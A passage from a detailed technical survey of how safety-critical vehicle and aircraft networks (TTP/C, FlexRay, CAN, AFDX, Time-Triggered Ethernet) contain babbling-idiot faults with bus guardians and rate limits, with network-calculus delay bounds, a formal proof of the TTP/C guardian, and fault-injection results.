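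FlexRay's guardians sit on the node's chip and use its power supply, so they probably have similar weaknesses. Each FlexRay cycle also has one part in which nodes have fixed slots and another in which they compete for the channel when they have something to send. A working guardian can protect the fixed slots, but a babbling node may still disrupt the other part. Rushby found no stated fault hypothesis for FlexRay and no mechanism against slightly-off-specification faults.

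In SPIDER, a node's interface sends each message to several separate units, which also act as the guardians. These units pass the message on to all the other interfaces, and each receiving interface takes the majority of the copies. With at least three interfaces and three units, the network can tolerate an arbitrary fault in any one of them, because the other two units outvote one that passes on a wrong message. NASA had published few details of SPIDER's scheduling at the time, so it is hard to tell how closely the guardians would have controlled each slot.

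### Local or central guardians

One argument for local guardians is that the bus is only wire, with no active parts that can babble. A local guardian that fails by blocking its path silences one node, whereas a hub that stops working disables a whole channel.

But a fully independent local guardian is expensive. A bus for critical functions has two channels, so each node needs two guardians. Kopetz and Bauer calculate that the node and its guardians then need three chip packages, three clocks and three power supplies. Four nodes therefore need twelve packages. In a star, where each node has its own cable to each of two hubs, four nodes need only six packages, one for each node and one for each hub. Twenty nodes need 60 packages on a bus with local guardians and 22 in a star.

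To save money, the developers of TTP/C put the local guardians of their prototype on the same chip as the node. Kopetz and Bauer consider this sufficient for systems that can move to a safe state when the nodes detect a problem, as a train can by stopping. For systems that have to keep operating, such as an aircraft in flight, they recommend the star.

The hub is physically separate from the nodes and can synchronise its clock without relying on any one of them. Because all the nodes share it, designers can justify making it more capable. Most importantly, besides opening and closing a path, it can receive C's signal, check whether it is valid, and send out a new one with correct voltages and timing. The receivers then no longer have to check C's marginal signal. If one hub accepts a late message and the other rejects it, every receiver still gets the copy from the hub that accepted it.

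TTP/C was designed for nodes that fail in a limited number of ways. Pfeifer and von Henke call this fault hypothesis "rather optimistic" and describe the central guardian as the component that turns arbitrary node failures into ones the protocol can handle. Their formal analysis of the protocol depends on the guardian doing this.

A hub can also help during startup, before the clocks agree and the time slots begin. In TTP/C, a node that receives no traffic for a certain time sends a message that the others use to set their clocks. A faulty node might send such a message with invalid contents and cause healthy nodes to shut down. Rushby reports that the proposed remedies included having the hub check these messages. FlexRay had a different weakness at startup, because its nodes derived the full schedule from the identities in the first messages they received. A node that sent a false identity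 could therefore take another's place for the rest of the journey.

A star also tolerates physical damage better than a pair of buses. Two buses have to run close together at every node, so an impact or fire at one node can cut both. In a star, damage at one node leaves the other nodes' cables intact, and designers can put the second hub away from the first.

The hub itself can fail, and because it contains active electronics, it is probably less reliable than a bus made of wire. A faulty hub that reshapes signals might also turn good signals into bad ones, so relying on a single one would be dangerous. Designers therefore install two, but two ordinary hubs may not be enough. Suppose each fails on average once in 100,000 hours and nobody can repair it in flight. The probability of losing both during a ten-hour flight is one in 100 million, or an average of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Rushby asks for better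 than 10⁻¹⁰ per hour from a network that carries several critical functions, so these hubs would fall short by a factor of ten.

Judging by these designs, the central guardian is the better choice when the system must keep working after a fault, provided the hubs are reliable enough. A local guardian on the node's chip stops ordinary babbling at low cost, but it is least dependable against faults in the chip or power supply it shares with the node.

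### Guarding a bus without a schedule

On CAN and other event-triggered buses, nodes transmit when something happens, such as a change in a sensor reading, so a guardian has no list of permitted times. Even a message produced at regular intervals appears on the bus at irregular ones, because it may have to wait behind higher-priority messages.

Broster and Burns considered three ways to connect a guardian to a CAN node. The guardian could sit on the bus as a separate node, read the traffic and shut down the faulty node through a direct wire. This keeps the two well separated, but the guardian acts only after a wrong message has reached the bus. The guardian could instead control the node's transmitter and require the node to request permission before each message, so that a message gets through only if the node requests it and the guardian allows it. Or the guardian could be the node's only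 connection to the network, in which case it has to handle the whole protocol and be very reliable.

If a bus guardian and its node share a clock, a clock that runs fast gives both the wrong time. If they have separate clocks, the clocks drift apart, and any mechanism that synchronises them creates a new connection through which a fault may spread. Time-triggered designs have this difficulty too, but they already need a synchronisation method that tolerates faulty clocks.

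Broster and Burns proposed that the guardian work out the permitted times for regularly sent messages from earlier traffic. Suppose C produces a message every 10 milliseconds, and each message may wait up to 3 milliseconds for the bus. If the first message appears on the bus at time 0, C may have produced it as early as −3 milliseconds, so the next could be ready at 7 milliseconds. The guardian therefore treats the next message as early only if it appears before then.

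If C produced the first message at time 0, the next is due at 10. A faulty message at 8 would be 2 milliseconds early, and the guardian would miss it. If the second message is instead correct and appears at 13, C cannot have produced it before 10, because no message waits longer than 3 milliseconds. In the next cycle, the guardian can then treat any message before 20 as early, and 20 is exactly when the next message is due. The guardian becomes more accurate as it observes messages with different waiting times.

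This rule fails when a message is late. The guardian would set the start of C's cycle too late and then reject healthy messages that arrive on time. Since late messages are much more common than babbling, Broster and Burns widened the window to allow for them. The guardian can still miss some early messages, but the error is never greater than the longest waiting time, 3 milliseconds in this example. Engineers can add that amount when they calculate the worst delay for the other nodes.

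This makes the method usable in principle, but the proposal assumed that the first message was correct, and it listed clock drift, faults common to the node and guardian, and failure of the guardian itself as open problems. It also applied only to regular messages, which are the easiest to predict.

*Overcoming Babbling-Idiot Failures in the FlexCAN Architecture*, by Buja, Zuccollo and Pimentel, describes a guardian with a simpler rule for FlexCAN, a version of CAN with duplicated nodes and buses. The guardian makes the node wait for a minimum time after each transmission, then opens the path for a limited period when the node requests to send. It doesn't predict when a message should appear. It needs only two timers and a logic gate, and its clock doesn't have to agree with the node's.

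An earlier guardian for CAN read the identifiers of messages on the bus to count how often its node transmitted. It could not detect a node that babbled with a false identifier, or one that kept sending the signals CAN uses to report errors. The simpler guardian avoids both problems by controlling the node's output directly, regardless of what the node sends.

The guardian is in effect a rate limit like the bandwidth allocation gap in AFDX, but it is a separate device beside the node. It guarantees that the other nodes have time to use the bus, although it cannot check whether a particular message should have been sent. Its gate comes before the transceiver, which puts voltages on the wires, so it cannot stop a short-circuited transceiver from holding the bus at 0. FlexCAN relies on its second bus for that case, but it still needs the guardian because a software fault can make a node babble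 on both buses.

### Time windows and rate limits in one switch

Kopetz, Ademaj and colleagues (2005), in *The Time-Triggered Ethernet (TTE) Design*, proposed to carry real-time and ordinary traffic on one Ethernet network. In its later form, Time-Triggered Ethernet combines a central guardian with the rate limits of AFDX. ECSS's *Time Triggered Ethernet* (2020), a draft standard for spacecraft from a body that includes the European Space Agency, describes three kinds of traffic:

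- **Time-triggered** frames have a scheduled sending time, and the switch checks that each arrives within its acceptance window.
- **Rate-constrained** frames follow the AFDX rules, and the switch keeps an account for each virtual link.
- **Best-effort** frames are ordinary Ethernet traffic. They use whatever capacity is left and have no guaranteed delivery.

The two kinds of policing catch different faults. If C sends a single time-triggered frame 100 microseconds early, the frame falls outside its window and the switch rejects it. An AFDX account would accept the same frame as long as enough budget remained. A narrow window also tightly limits C if it babbles at full speed. At 100 megabits per second, the shortest frame and the gap after it take 6.72 microseconds, so at most one frame can begin within a 4-microsecond window.

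Time windows depend on synchronised clocks. If a healthy node's clock drifts too far, the switch rejects all its time-triggered frames, even though the node sends them at the right rate. A rate limit needs only the switch's own clock, so it would still pass them. This is a reason to use time windows for data that must arrive at an exact moment, and rate limits for data that only has to arrive within some maximum delay.

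When time-triggered and ordinary traffic share a cable, a time-triggered frame may become due while the switch is still sending a long ordinary one. ECSS gives three solutions. The switch can abandon the ordinary frame, which is then lost. It can finish that frame first, which delays the time-triggered one by up to 124 microseconds at 100 megabits per second, or about half a slot in the example with four nodes. Or it can keep the cable free before each scheduled frame, which avoids the delay but wastes capacity. Any delay doesn't grow from switch to switch, because the next switch holds the frame until its own scheduled sending time.

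The switches also help to set the clocks. Selected end systems send them special timing frames, and each switch combines the times it receives and sends back a corrected time. The switch uses only one timing frame from each end system per cycle, so a babbling end system cannot gain extra influence over the result by sending many. As in TTP/C, tolerating one arbitrarily faulty clock requires four participating clocks, and tolerating two requires seven.

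This gives the switch even more responsibility than the hub of a TTP/C star, so a babbling switch would be a serious failure. ECSS rules this out by requiring the switches that set the clocks to consist of two halves that check each other. With this design, the fault hypothesis is that a faulty switch may lose frames or deliver them to only some receivers, but cannot create new ones. The network can then survive either one end system that fails arbitrarily or one faulty switch. During startup, it can survive both at once only if the end systems that supply the time are also designed to limit how they can fail.

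## What mathematical proofs guarantee, and on what assumptions

Limiting each sender's traffic keeps a faulty computer from taking over the network, but engineers still have to show how late a healthy computer's messages can be. According to Ridouard, Scharbarg and Fraboul, engineers working on AFDX have to prove that no switch queue overflows and that every frame's delay has an upper limit. The usual method is network calculus, a theory of worst-case delays that dates from the early 1990s. *Quality and Cost of Deterministic Network Calculus* (Bondorf, Nikolaus and Schmitt, 2016) reports that engineers used it to certify the A380's AFDX network.

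On a time-triggered bus, the schedule already fixes the delays, so the proofs concern whether working nodes still receive the same messages when another node fails.

### Two curves and the distance between them

Network calculus uses limits on traffic instead of the exact time of each frame. An arrival curve gives the most data that a sender can offer in any period of length t:

b + r·t

Here b is the burst, the most the sender can send at once, and r is the sender's long-term rate. For an AFDX virtual link, b is the cap of the switch's account and r is the account's refill rate.

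A service curve gives the minimum amount of data that a switch port delivers within time t while frames are waiting. For most ports, it is zero until a latency T has passed and R·(t − T) after that, where R is the port's speed.

Suppose the traffic starts at time 0 and frames leave in the order they arrived. By time t, at most b + r·t has arrived, and the port has delivered all of it by time T + (b + r·t)/R. The last data to arrive has therefore waited at most

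T + (b + r·t)/R − t

If r is no greater than R, this is largest at t = 0, so

delay ≤ b/R + T

*Computationally Efficient Worst-Case Analysis of Flow-Controlled Networks With Network Calculus* (Zippo and Stea, 2023) describes this limit as the greatest horizontal distance between the two curves. The greatest vertical distance, b + r·T, is the longest the queue can get.

The proof holds only if the traffic stays below its arrival curve. On an ordinary network, engineers would have to trust the sender to keep it there. An AFDX switch polices the traffic by discarding whatever exceeds the account, so the traffic that reaches the output port stays below the curve even if the sender has failed.

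### Fifty virtual links at one port

Take 50 virtual links like the one in the earlier example, with 200-byte frames and a gap of 8 milliseconds, all leaving through one port at 100 megabits per second. Each has a burst of 233.75 bytes, or 1,870 bits, and a rate of 0.22 megabits per second. Assume that the port has a latency of 0.1 milliseconds. Then

b = 50 × 1,870 = 93,500 bits

r = 50 × 0.22 = 11 Mbit/s

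delay ≤ 0.935 ms + 0.1 ms ≈ 1.04 ms

The queue never exceeds 94,600 bits, about 54 of these frames at full size. ARINC requires the port to have space for at least 512 frames, so the queue fits easily.

Suppose one sender fails and transmits continuously at 100 megabits per second. If the switch polices that sender's virtual link, the burst b and rate r stay the same, and the other 49 links keep their delay bound of 1.04 milliseconds.

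Without policing, the total rate is 49 × 0.22 + 100 = 110.78 megabits per second, more than the port can send. The delay then has no finite bound, because it grows by about 0.108 milliseconds for every millisecond that the fault lasts. A new frame may wait 109 milliseconds after one second, and more than a second after ten seconds.

A real port with room for 512 frames would fill in less than a tenth of a second. The delay formula applies only if the switch drops no frames, so it no longer holds once the queue overflows.

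*Forward End-To-End delay Analysis for AFDX networks* (Benammar, Ridouard and colleagues, 2017) expresses the same condition as a load. A port's load is the sum, over all its virtual links, of the time needed to send the link's largest frame divided by the link's minimum interval between frames. A load below 1 guarantees that the port will eventually empty its queue. The 50 policed links have a load of 0.11. If one of them is unpoliced and babbling, the load is 1.11.

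### Following a frame through several switches

If one frame waits the full 1.04 milliseconds in the first switch's queue and the next frame of the same link hardly waits, they reach the second switch closer together. The link's burst can therefore grow from 233.75 bytes to about 262, an increase equal to what its account gains in 1.035 milliseconds.

The analysis of the first switch supplies the jitter value J for the second, where J must rise from 0.5 to about 1.54 milliseconds. If 50 such links meet at a similar port in the second switch, the bound there is 1.15 milliseconds, and the bound for both switches together is 2.18 milliseconds.

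In a network without loops, the general procedure is to analyse the ports in order from the senders to the receivers. The 2026 paper *Sub-additive service curves in the Network Calculus analysis* describes this procedure and restates the theorems behind it. In a network with loops, the burst at one port may depend on the delay at a second port, which in turn depends on the burst at the first. The calculation then has no obvious starting point, and Bondorf and colleagues exclude such networks from their analysis.

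A delay bound can be wrong if it ignores how bursts grow as traffic crosses switches. *Negotiating strict latency limits for dynamic real-time services in vehicular time-sensitive networks* (2025) compared a published formula for the delay at one switch with simulations of car networks. The formula gave the same result however many switches the traffic had already crossed, and it did not provide a valid bound.

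Adding up the bounds is safe, but it counts a frame's own burst again at every switch. Engineers can avoid this by combining the service curves of all the ports on a path into one curve, whose latency is the sum of the ports' latencies and whose rate is that of the slowest port. For one of our links with two such ports to itself, the separate bounds add up to 0.238 milliseconds, while the combined curve gives 0.219. *Incorporating TSN/BLS in AFDX for Mixed-Criticality Avionics Applications* (Finzi, Mifdaoui and colleagues, 2017) includes this result under its usual name, "pay bursts only once". According to Benammar and colleagues, the version of the analysis that Airbus uses for certification leaves it out and uses a different improvement, for frames that share a cable.

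### Why the bounds are too high

A calculated bound is usually longer than any delay that could occur. *Worst-case end-to-end delay analysis of an avionics AFDX network*, by Bauer, Scharbarg and Fraboul, attributes this partly to the way network calculus combines the worst case at every switch on the path. The traffic that produces the longest queue at one switch may be unable to produce the longest queue at the next, in which case no single frame could meet both.

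The curves also overstate the traffic. In the example, the arrival curve allows each link 1,870 bits at once, but only one full-size frame of 1,760 bits can arrive in the first 7.5 milliseconds. Fifty such frames take 0.88 milliseconds to send. Adding the latency gives a bound of 0.98 milliseconds instead of 1.04.

Treating frames on the same cable as if they could arrive together causes a larger error. Suppose the 50 links reach the switch over five cables, ten on each. Each cable delivers its frames one after another, so in a time t it can bring at most one full frame plus 100 megabits per second × t. While frames arrive over all five cables, the output port is already sending some of them. Combining this limit with the original arrival curves lowers the bound to 0.88 milliseconds. If all 50 links shared one incoming cable of the same speed, the frames would hardly queue, and the bound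 would be 0.12 milliseconds.

Engineers call this grouping. Bauer and colleagues report that it improved the bounds by an average of 25% on an industrial AFDX network.

Bounds that are too high do not endanger the aircraft, but they lead designers to reserve capacity that the traffic never needs. It is hard to say how much capacity this wastes. Mancuso, Louis and Caccamo, in *Improving Bandwidth Utilization With Deterministic Delivery Guarantees in AFDX through Traffic Phase-Shifting*, calculated that AFDX could use only 40% to 49% of a cable's capacity, but they applied the 500-microsecond jitter limit to queues in the switch. ARINC applies that limit at the end system's output, so their figure is not a general limit on how much of a switch's cable AFDX can use.

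### What other methods gain

The trajectory approach follows one frame along its whole path and counts the other frames that could delay it. This avoids adding up worst cases that cannot occur together. Bauer and colleagues tested it on an industrial network with nearly 1,000 virtual links and more than 6,000 paths between senders and receivers. Its bounds were 10.5% lower than those of network calculus on average, and lower on about 92% of the paths. On individual paths, they ranged from 34% lower to 18% higher.

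The method did worst for links with short frames. At each switch, it counts one frame twice, and if that frame is unknown, it has to use the largest one that might be there. This adds a lot to the bound of a short frame that meets long ones. Bauer and colleagues recommended calculating both bounds for each path and keeping the lower one.

That advice is safe only if both methods give true upper bounds, and the trajectory approach did not always do so. Li, Cros and George (2014), in *The Trajectory approach for AFDX FIFO networks revisited and corrected*, analysed a small network in which it gave a bound of 160 microseconds, although a frame could take 180. They found that the bound was too low because the method considered the wrong time interval at the sender and subtracted too much for frames that arrive one after another on the same cable. If the network had been certified using the lower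 figure, delays could have exceeded the certified limit without any fault.

Li and colleagues proposed a correction, but Benammar and colleagues point out that it also lacked a formal proof. Benammar's group developed a third method, called Forward Analysis, and proved it. For each moment, they count the whole frames that could have arrived at a port by then and subtract what the port has sent. They take the largest remainder as the worst-case queue and carry the resulting delay forward to the next port.

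They tested all three methods on an A380-type network with 96 end systems, eight switches, 983 virtual links and 6,412 paths. The Forward Analysis bounds were on average 4.7% lower than those of network calculus and 11.8% lower than those of the corrected trajectory approach. This suggests that Li and colleagues' correction removed the trajectory approach's average advantage over network calculus, although the earlier comparison used a slightly different network. No method gave the lowest bound on every path.

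Unlike the other methods, the trajectory approach gives no result for a virtual link if the loads it meets along its path add up to more than 1, even if no single port is overloaded. Benammar and colleagues could not use it on their test network of ten virtual links for this reason. Forward Analysis worked there and gave bounds up to 28.8% lower than those from network calculus.

None of these comparisons shows how far the bounds are from the true worst case. Model checking, in which a computer examines every possible sequence of events in a model of the network, can find the worst case for small networks. But the number of sequences grows too fast for this to work on a complete aircraft network, so Benammar and colleagues could only compare one upper bound with another.

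Methods that calculate exact worst cases by optimisation have the same difficulty. Bondorf and colleagues explain that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly as networks grow. For a tree of just 15 switches, one exact method must solve almost 22 million optimisation problems. A simplified version still took 13 days for a network of fewer than 200 devices. A standard form of network calculus took a small fraction of that time, but its bounds were 15.2% higher on average and at most 72.7% higher. Bondorf and colleagues then designed a faster search whose bounds were, on average, within 1.1% of the simplified version's.

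Calculation time is no longer a serious obstacle for AFDX. Forward Analysis took 2.12 seconds for the complete A380-type network. Calculations can take longer when the switch uses a different method to choose the next frame. *Deficit Round-Robin* (2021) analysed an Airbus test network of almost the same size in which each port served several queues in turn, and its calculations took between 72 and 130 minutes.

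In 2025 and 2026, researchers also applied network calculus to Time-Sensitive Networking (TSN), a newer family of Ethernet standards. *Efficient Adaptive Bandwidth Allocation for Deadline-Aware Online Admission Control in Time-Sensitive Networking* (2025) uses the distance between the curves at each port to decide whether a running network can accept new traffic. AFDX doesn't need to make this decision in flight, because its links and budgets are fixed. *TSNBench* (2026) tests language models on questions about TSN. For one type of traffic, it uses network calculus to find the correct answers, adding the bounds from each port. *LUDB++* (2026) extends an existing form of network calculus to networks that shape their traffic, which could make it relevant to AFDX.

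### A machine-checked proof for the guardian

Pfeifer and von Henke (2007), in *Modular Formal Analysis of the Central Guardian in the Time-Triggered Architecture*, used PVS, a program that checks every step of a proof, to analyse how TTP/C behaves with and without guardians. They wanted to establish three properties:

- Validity: if a working node sends a correct frame, every working receiver accepts it.
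- Agreement: if one working receiver accepts a frame, all the others do too.
- Authenticity: a working receiver accepts a frame only if it comes from the node scheduled to send in that slot.

They first derived seven requirements that the communication channels must meet for these properties to hold. The most demanding is that in every slot, at least one working channel carries a transmission from no more than one node. A plain wire cannot ensure this, because it cannot stop a faulty node from transmitting.

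For a network without guardians, Pfeifer and von Henke had to assume that even a faulty node describes the current state of the protocol correctly in its frames, never sends an otherwise correct frame in another node's slot, and leaves at least one working channel free outside its own slot. A babbling idiot that transmits on both channels breaks the last assumption, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

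With guardians, the proof uses nine hypotheses about the guardians and needs no assumptions about how a faulty node behaves. Suppose node C babbles during A's slot while A sends a correct frame. A working guardian passes on A's frame and nothing from C. Since the guardian cannot create frames of its own, A's frame is the only one on the channel, and all working receivers accept it.

In C's own slot, the guardian blocks a frame that starts outside the permitted time. If the signal breaks the coding rules, or the frame contains the wrong protocol state, the guardian stops the transmission partway, which damages the frame for every receiver. Whatever C does, the receivers get a correct frame from C, a damaged one, or nothing, and TTP/C can tolerate all three.

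Pfeifer and von Henke proved that a network with guardians and arbitrary node failures meets the seven channel requirements, which imply Validity, Agreement and Authenticity. They had hoped to prove the stronger result that this network satisfies every assumption they had made for the network without guardians, but this turned out to be too difficult. A separate proof about TTP/C that directly uses the old assumptions about faulty nodes therefore does not automatically carry over to the guarded network.

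The proof also counts a node as working only if its clock is synchronised and it agrees with the other working nodes about the protocol's state. Pfeifer, von Henke and other researchers had already analysed the clock and membership algorithms separately. Since those algorithms depend on messages arriving correctly, a complete proof would have to show that correct communication in earlier slots keeps the nodes synchronised for later ones. Pfeifer and von Henke did not combine the proofs in this way.

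The proof covers both central and local guardians, provided both perform the same checks. With local guardians, a channel counts as working only if every guardian on it works, so a bus with 20 nodes needs 20 working guardians per channel, while a star needs one. The proof also requires a working guardian on at least one channel in every slot, including when a node has just failed. A guardian on the same chip as its node may fail with the node, and the proof cannot rule this out.

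### Conditions that engineers must establish separately

Neither kind of proof says how likely its assumptions are to hold. The most important ones are similar for AFDX and for the guardian:

| Assumption | AFDX delay bound | Guardian proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct tables | The switches enforce the same budgets and routes that engineers used in the calculation | The nodes and guardians have the correct schedule |
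| Working protection | The switches police every frame and send at the assumed speed | At least one channel has a working guardian in every slot |
| Faults within the hypothesis | A faulty sender can exceed its budget, but the switches on the path work | A node can fail in any way, but a faulty guardian only goes silent |

A wrong table can invalidate the result without any hardware fault. Suppose the file loaded into the switch gives one of the 50 links the largest permitted budget, a full-size frame every millisecond, while the calculation used the correct, smaller budget. If that sender babbles, frames from the other links may wait 1.20 milliseconds instead of 1.04, even though the switch correctly enforces the budget in the file. A theorem prover would not catch a similar error in a guardian's schedule either, because the proof takes the schedule as given.

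The bound of 1.04 milliseconds also assumes that the port sends frames in the order they arrived. Bondorf and colleagues avoid this assumption because some switches reorder frames internally. Without it, the other 49 links' frames could always go first, and the bound rises to 1.16 milliseconds. An engineer who knows only the port's speed and latency would have to use the higher figure.

Even a correct bound covers only part of the time between a sensor reading and a control action. Benammar and colleagues stop their calculation when the frame leaves the last switch, because the time the receiving computer needs depends on its own software. A control system's designer has to add that time.

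Whether a broken guardian goes silent depends on its hardware. A hub that reshapes signals may damage them instead. Pfeifer and von Henke assume this doesn't happen, so engineers have to show by other means that it is rare enough.

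## What happens when engineers inject faults

The proofs assume that chips, clocks and guardians behave as specified. Engineers check this assumption by fault injection. They deliberately cause a fault in one node, record whether the other nodes keep working, and repeat the experiment thousands of times. Then they count the faults whose effects spread beyond the faulty node.

Engineers inject faults because waiting for natural ones would take far too long. A failure with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour occurs on average once in about 114,000 years of operation. Eriksson, Vinter and colleagues, who built a fault-injection platform for TTP and FlexRay, note that the industrial standard IEC 61508 also requires fault injection when a manufacturer claims that a system detects more than 90% of its dangerous failures.

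### How to cause a fault

Engineers can start with a simulation. They flip one bit in a computer model of the chip and let the model keep running. They can do this before the chip exists and in any part of it, but it tests the model rather than the finished chip.

Engineers can inject faults into real hardware by running a program that overwrites the node's memory or registers. They can also use external equipment to hold one of the chip's pins at 0 or 1 for a few microseconds, which disturbs the signals entering or leaving the chip. Or they can bombard the chip with heavy ions, charged particles that flip bits inside it. Radiation produces faults that nobody thought to program, but engineers cannot choose exactly where the faults occur.

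Many injected faults have no effect. Holding a pin at 1 changes nothing if the pin was already at 1, and a flipped bit does no harm if the chip overwrites it before using it. Some studies count these faults in their percentages and others leave them out.

### The experiments that called for a guardian

Two European projects injected faults into Kopetz's time-triggered network. The first ran in 1992 and 1993, several years before the first TTP/C chip, and tested a prototype with a new chip for synchronising clocks. According to Kopetz and Bauer, extensive experiments showed that a safety-critical network with shared channels needs an independent guardian to prevent babbling.

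FTMP's designers had reached a similar view in the 1970s by reasoning about failures. The experiments added direct evidence that a time-triggered node's own error checks may not stop it from transmitting outside its slot. How often this happened hardly matters, because if a node babbles even once in the laboratory, designers have to assume that it can also do so in service.

The second project tested TTP/C chips that already contained a guardian, though one that was only partly independent of its node.

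### Heavy ions on a bus and in a star

The Fault Injection for TTA (FIT) project ran from 2000 to 2002. Its main aim, according to the project's *Fault Injection for TTA*, was to test the ideas behind the Time-Triggered Architecture on the prototype TTP/C chip. According to Blanc, Bonastre and Gil's *Dependability assessment of by-wire control systems using fault injection*, the Vienna University of Technology injected faults by software, Chalmers University in Sweden used heavy ions, two Czech universities used simulation, and the Polytechnic University of Valencia used both simulation and pin forcing.

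In *Heavy-ion Fault Injection in the Time-triggered Communication Protocol* (2003), Sivencrona, Johannessen and colleagues bombarded one node with heavy ions in networks of four and five nodes connected by a bus. Faults in this node caused working nodes to disagree and sometimes endangered the whole network. The vulnerability seemed to depend on the number of nodes, so a test on four nodes may not predict how a network of twenty will behave.

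Many of these failures began with signals slightly outside specification, which a guardian that only opens and closes the path cannot stop. *Protocol Membership Agreement in Distributed Communication System* (2003), which also describes heavy-ion tests on the first TTP/C chip, attributes the failures partly to the protocol's strict membership rules, which can remove healthy nodes after a disagreement.

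Ademaj, Sivencrona and colleagues then compared the bus with a star in *Evaluation of Fault Handling of the Time-Triggered Architecture* (2003). They repeated the software and heavy-ion experiments in which errors had spread on the bus, but with central hubs that could isolate a faulty node, and observed no spread to working nodes.

This is good evidence for the star because both layouts faced the same kinds of faults. It agrees with the formal proof, which holds only if the guardian blocks more than badly timed transmissions. But the faults were in a node, so the comparison provides little evidence about what happens when a hub fails.

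### How one bad frame stopped every node

The Valencia group found failures in which no node babbled. *Experiences during the Experimental Validation of the Time-Triggered Architecture* describes simulations of the first TTP/C chip in which Blanc, Gracia and Gil injected 3,000 faults into the main control unit and its instruction register, and 2,000 into the checksum and timing units. Each fault lasted between half a slot and a full slot.

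Between 37% and 39% of the injected faults caused an error, depending on the unit. Between 1.1% and 2.6% of those errors, or about 0.4% to 1% of all injected faults, led to a failure in which all the nodes stopped transmitting.

The shutdown began when a fault corrupted a frame's checksum and the other nodes correctly rejected the frame. TTP/C also makes each node check whether it belongs to the majority, and the chip implemented this check incorrectly. If the rejected frame was the first one sent, and the sender had used only one of the two channels, every node shut down. A guardian could not have prevented this, because the faulty node had transmitted at the right time.

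TTTech, which made the chip, corrected the mistake in the second version. Blanc, Gracia and Gil then injected 1,000 faults into each of three units of the new chip. About 940 of the 3,000 faults caused an error, but none caused a failure. The correction probably worked, because at the first chip's rates about 16 faults would have caused a failure, or about eight if only faults in the first round could trigger the shutdown.

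Pin forcing exposed another mistake in the majority check. For these tests, Blanc and colleagues used four nodes running a simulated brake control system from Volvo. They injected a short pulse just before a frame was due. Nodes that had already opened their reception windows received both the pulse and the frame, while the others received only the frame.

On the first chip, a node that received both counted two invalid frames. Before transmitting, a node must have counted more valid frames than invalid frames and silent slots combined. If a node counts only the frames from the other three nodes, one disturbed slot gives it two invalid frames and leaves two valid ones, so it shuts down. Its silent slot then counts against the remaining nodes. In the experiment, all four nodes shut down one after another.

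The second chip counts at most one invalid frame per slot. In the example, the node then has two valid frames and one invalid one, so it continues. This change limits how much a single disturbance can affect the majority check.

### Testing the guardian and the second channel

Otherwise, the TTP/C chip contained the faults well. In 3,000 experiments, Blanc and colleagues forced pulses onto single pins that connect the chip to the bus, and the working nodes always remained consistent. Some of these pulses imitated a babbling node by switching on a node's transmitter during another node's slot.

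The tests also showed that the two channels are not fully independent inside a node. In 2% of the experiments with babbling pulses, one pulse made the faulty node misread the frame on both channels. The majority check usually caught the error. But if the pulse came just before the faulty node's own slot, the node transmitted once more before the membership list revealed the problem. TTP/C needed both the majority check and the membership list to detect all these faults.

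The guardian on the second chip had its own 16-megahertz oscillator, which Blanc and colleagues disturbed 1,000 times while frames were passing. The guardian detected the disturbances, and the node rejoined after several rounds without causing a collision. This supports the formal proof's assumption that a faulty guardian goes silent, at least for faults in its clock. The experiment did not test a guardian whose power supply or output circuit had failed.

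They also found a mistake that they could reproduce independently with pin forcing and simulation. The host, the node's main processor, must regularly tell the TTP/C chip that it is still running. When a fault corrupted this signal, the chip correctly stopped transmitting but didn't send the interrupt that its specification required to warn the host. That both methods reproduced the mistake suggests it came from the chip's design rather than from a damaged test board.

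### Wrong data in a correct frame

The host also writes its data into a memory that the TTP/C chip reads before calculating the frame's checksum. If a fault changes the data there, neither the checksum nor the guardian can catch the wrong value.

Blanc and colleagues held one line of the memory's data bus at 0 in 1,500 experiments and at 1 in another 1,500. The faults lasted 0.5 to 5 microseconds. With no extra checks on the data, 55% of the faults at 0 produced undetected errors, compared with 12% of those at 1. Holding the line at 1 usually caused an error in the host processor or its operating system, which made the fault easier to detect.

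The only deliberate difference between the two tests was the value on the line, yet one result was more than four times the other. The results also depend on which faults are counted. About a quarter of the faults at 0 had no effect because the line was already at 0, and excluding them raises the share of undetected errors from 55% to 72%.

To catch these errors, Blanc and colleagues proposed that the application add its own check values before passing the data to the network.

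### The gap in FlexRay's guardian

Lari, Dehbashi and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Babbling Idiot Failures in FlexRay-Based Networkes*, measured how often a guardian stops babbling. They simulated four FlexRay nodes on one bus and flipped bits in the communication controller of one node 35,680 times. They counted a babbling failure when the faulty node's transmission conflicted with another node's.

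| Part of the controller | Faults | Babbling without a guardian | Babbling with a guardian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clock synchronisation | 12,480 | 1,007 (8.07%) | 125 (1.00%) |
| Signal coding | 9,300 | 157 (1.69%) | 75 (0.81%) |
| Host interface | 7,000 | 355 (5.07%) | 17 (0.24%) |
| Bus access | 4,100 | 113 (2.76%) | 51 (1.24%) |
| Operation control | 2,800 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole controller | 35,680 | 1,632 (4.57%) | 268 (0.75%) |

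The guardian prevented about five out of six babbling failures. The rest all occurred in the part of the FlexRay cycle where nodes have no fixed slots. The guardian left the node's path open throughout that part, as the preliminary FlexRay specification required.

FlexRay divides this part of the cycle into very short slots, and each node may start a message only in the slots assigned to it. Lari and colleagues changed the guardian so that it opens the path only at the start of one of the node's slots. The guardian then closes the path at the end of the slot if the node sends nothing, or at the end of the message if it sends one. With this change, none of the 35,680 faults caused babbling.

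The experiment injected faults only into the controller, and a simulation of this kind does not include a power supply that the controller and guardian might share. The results therefore show that the new rule closes the gap when the guardian works, but not how often a real node and its guardian would fail together.

### From a percentage to a failure rate

The figure of 0.75% depends on where the faults were injected, so it is not an estimate of the share of FlexRay nodes that babble or of the share of faults in service that would cause babbling. More than a third of the injected faults were in the clock synchronisation unit, the part most likely to cause babbling without a guardian. If each of the five parts had received the same number of faults, the total would have been about 3.5% without a guardian and 0.66% with one.

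The guardian's apparent benefit depends on this choice too. The guardian prevented 95% of the babbling caused by faults in the host interface, but only about half of that caused by faults in signal coding. Lari and colleagues observed each fault for at most three communication cycles, so they would have missed babbling that started later.

To estimate a failure rate, engineers also need to know how often faults occur:

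babbling failures per hour = faults per hour × share of faults that cause babbling

Suppose a controller has one fault of this kind every 10,000 hours, and 0.75% of these faults cause babbling. The node would then babble at a rate of 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 750 times the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for the most critical aircraft functions.

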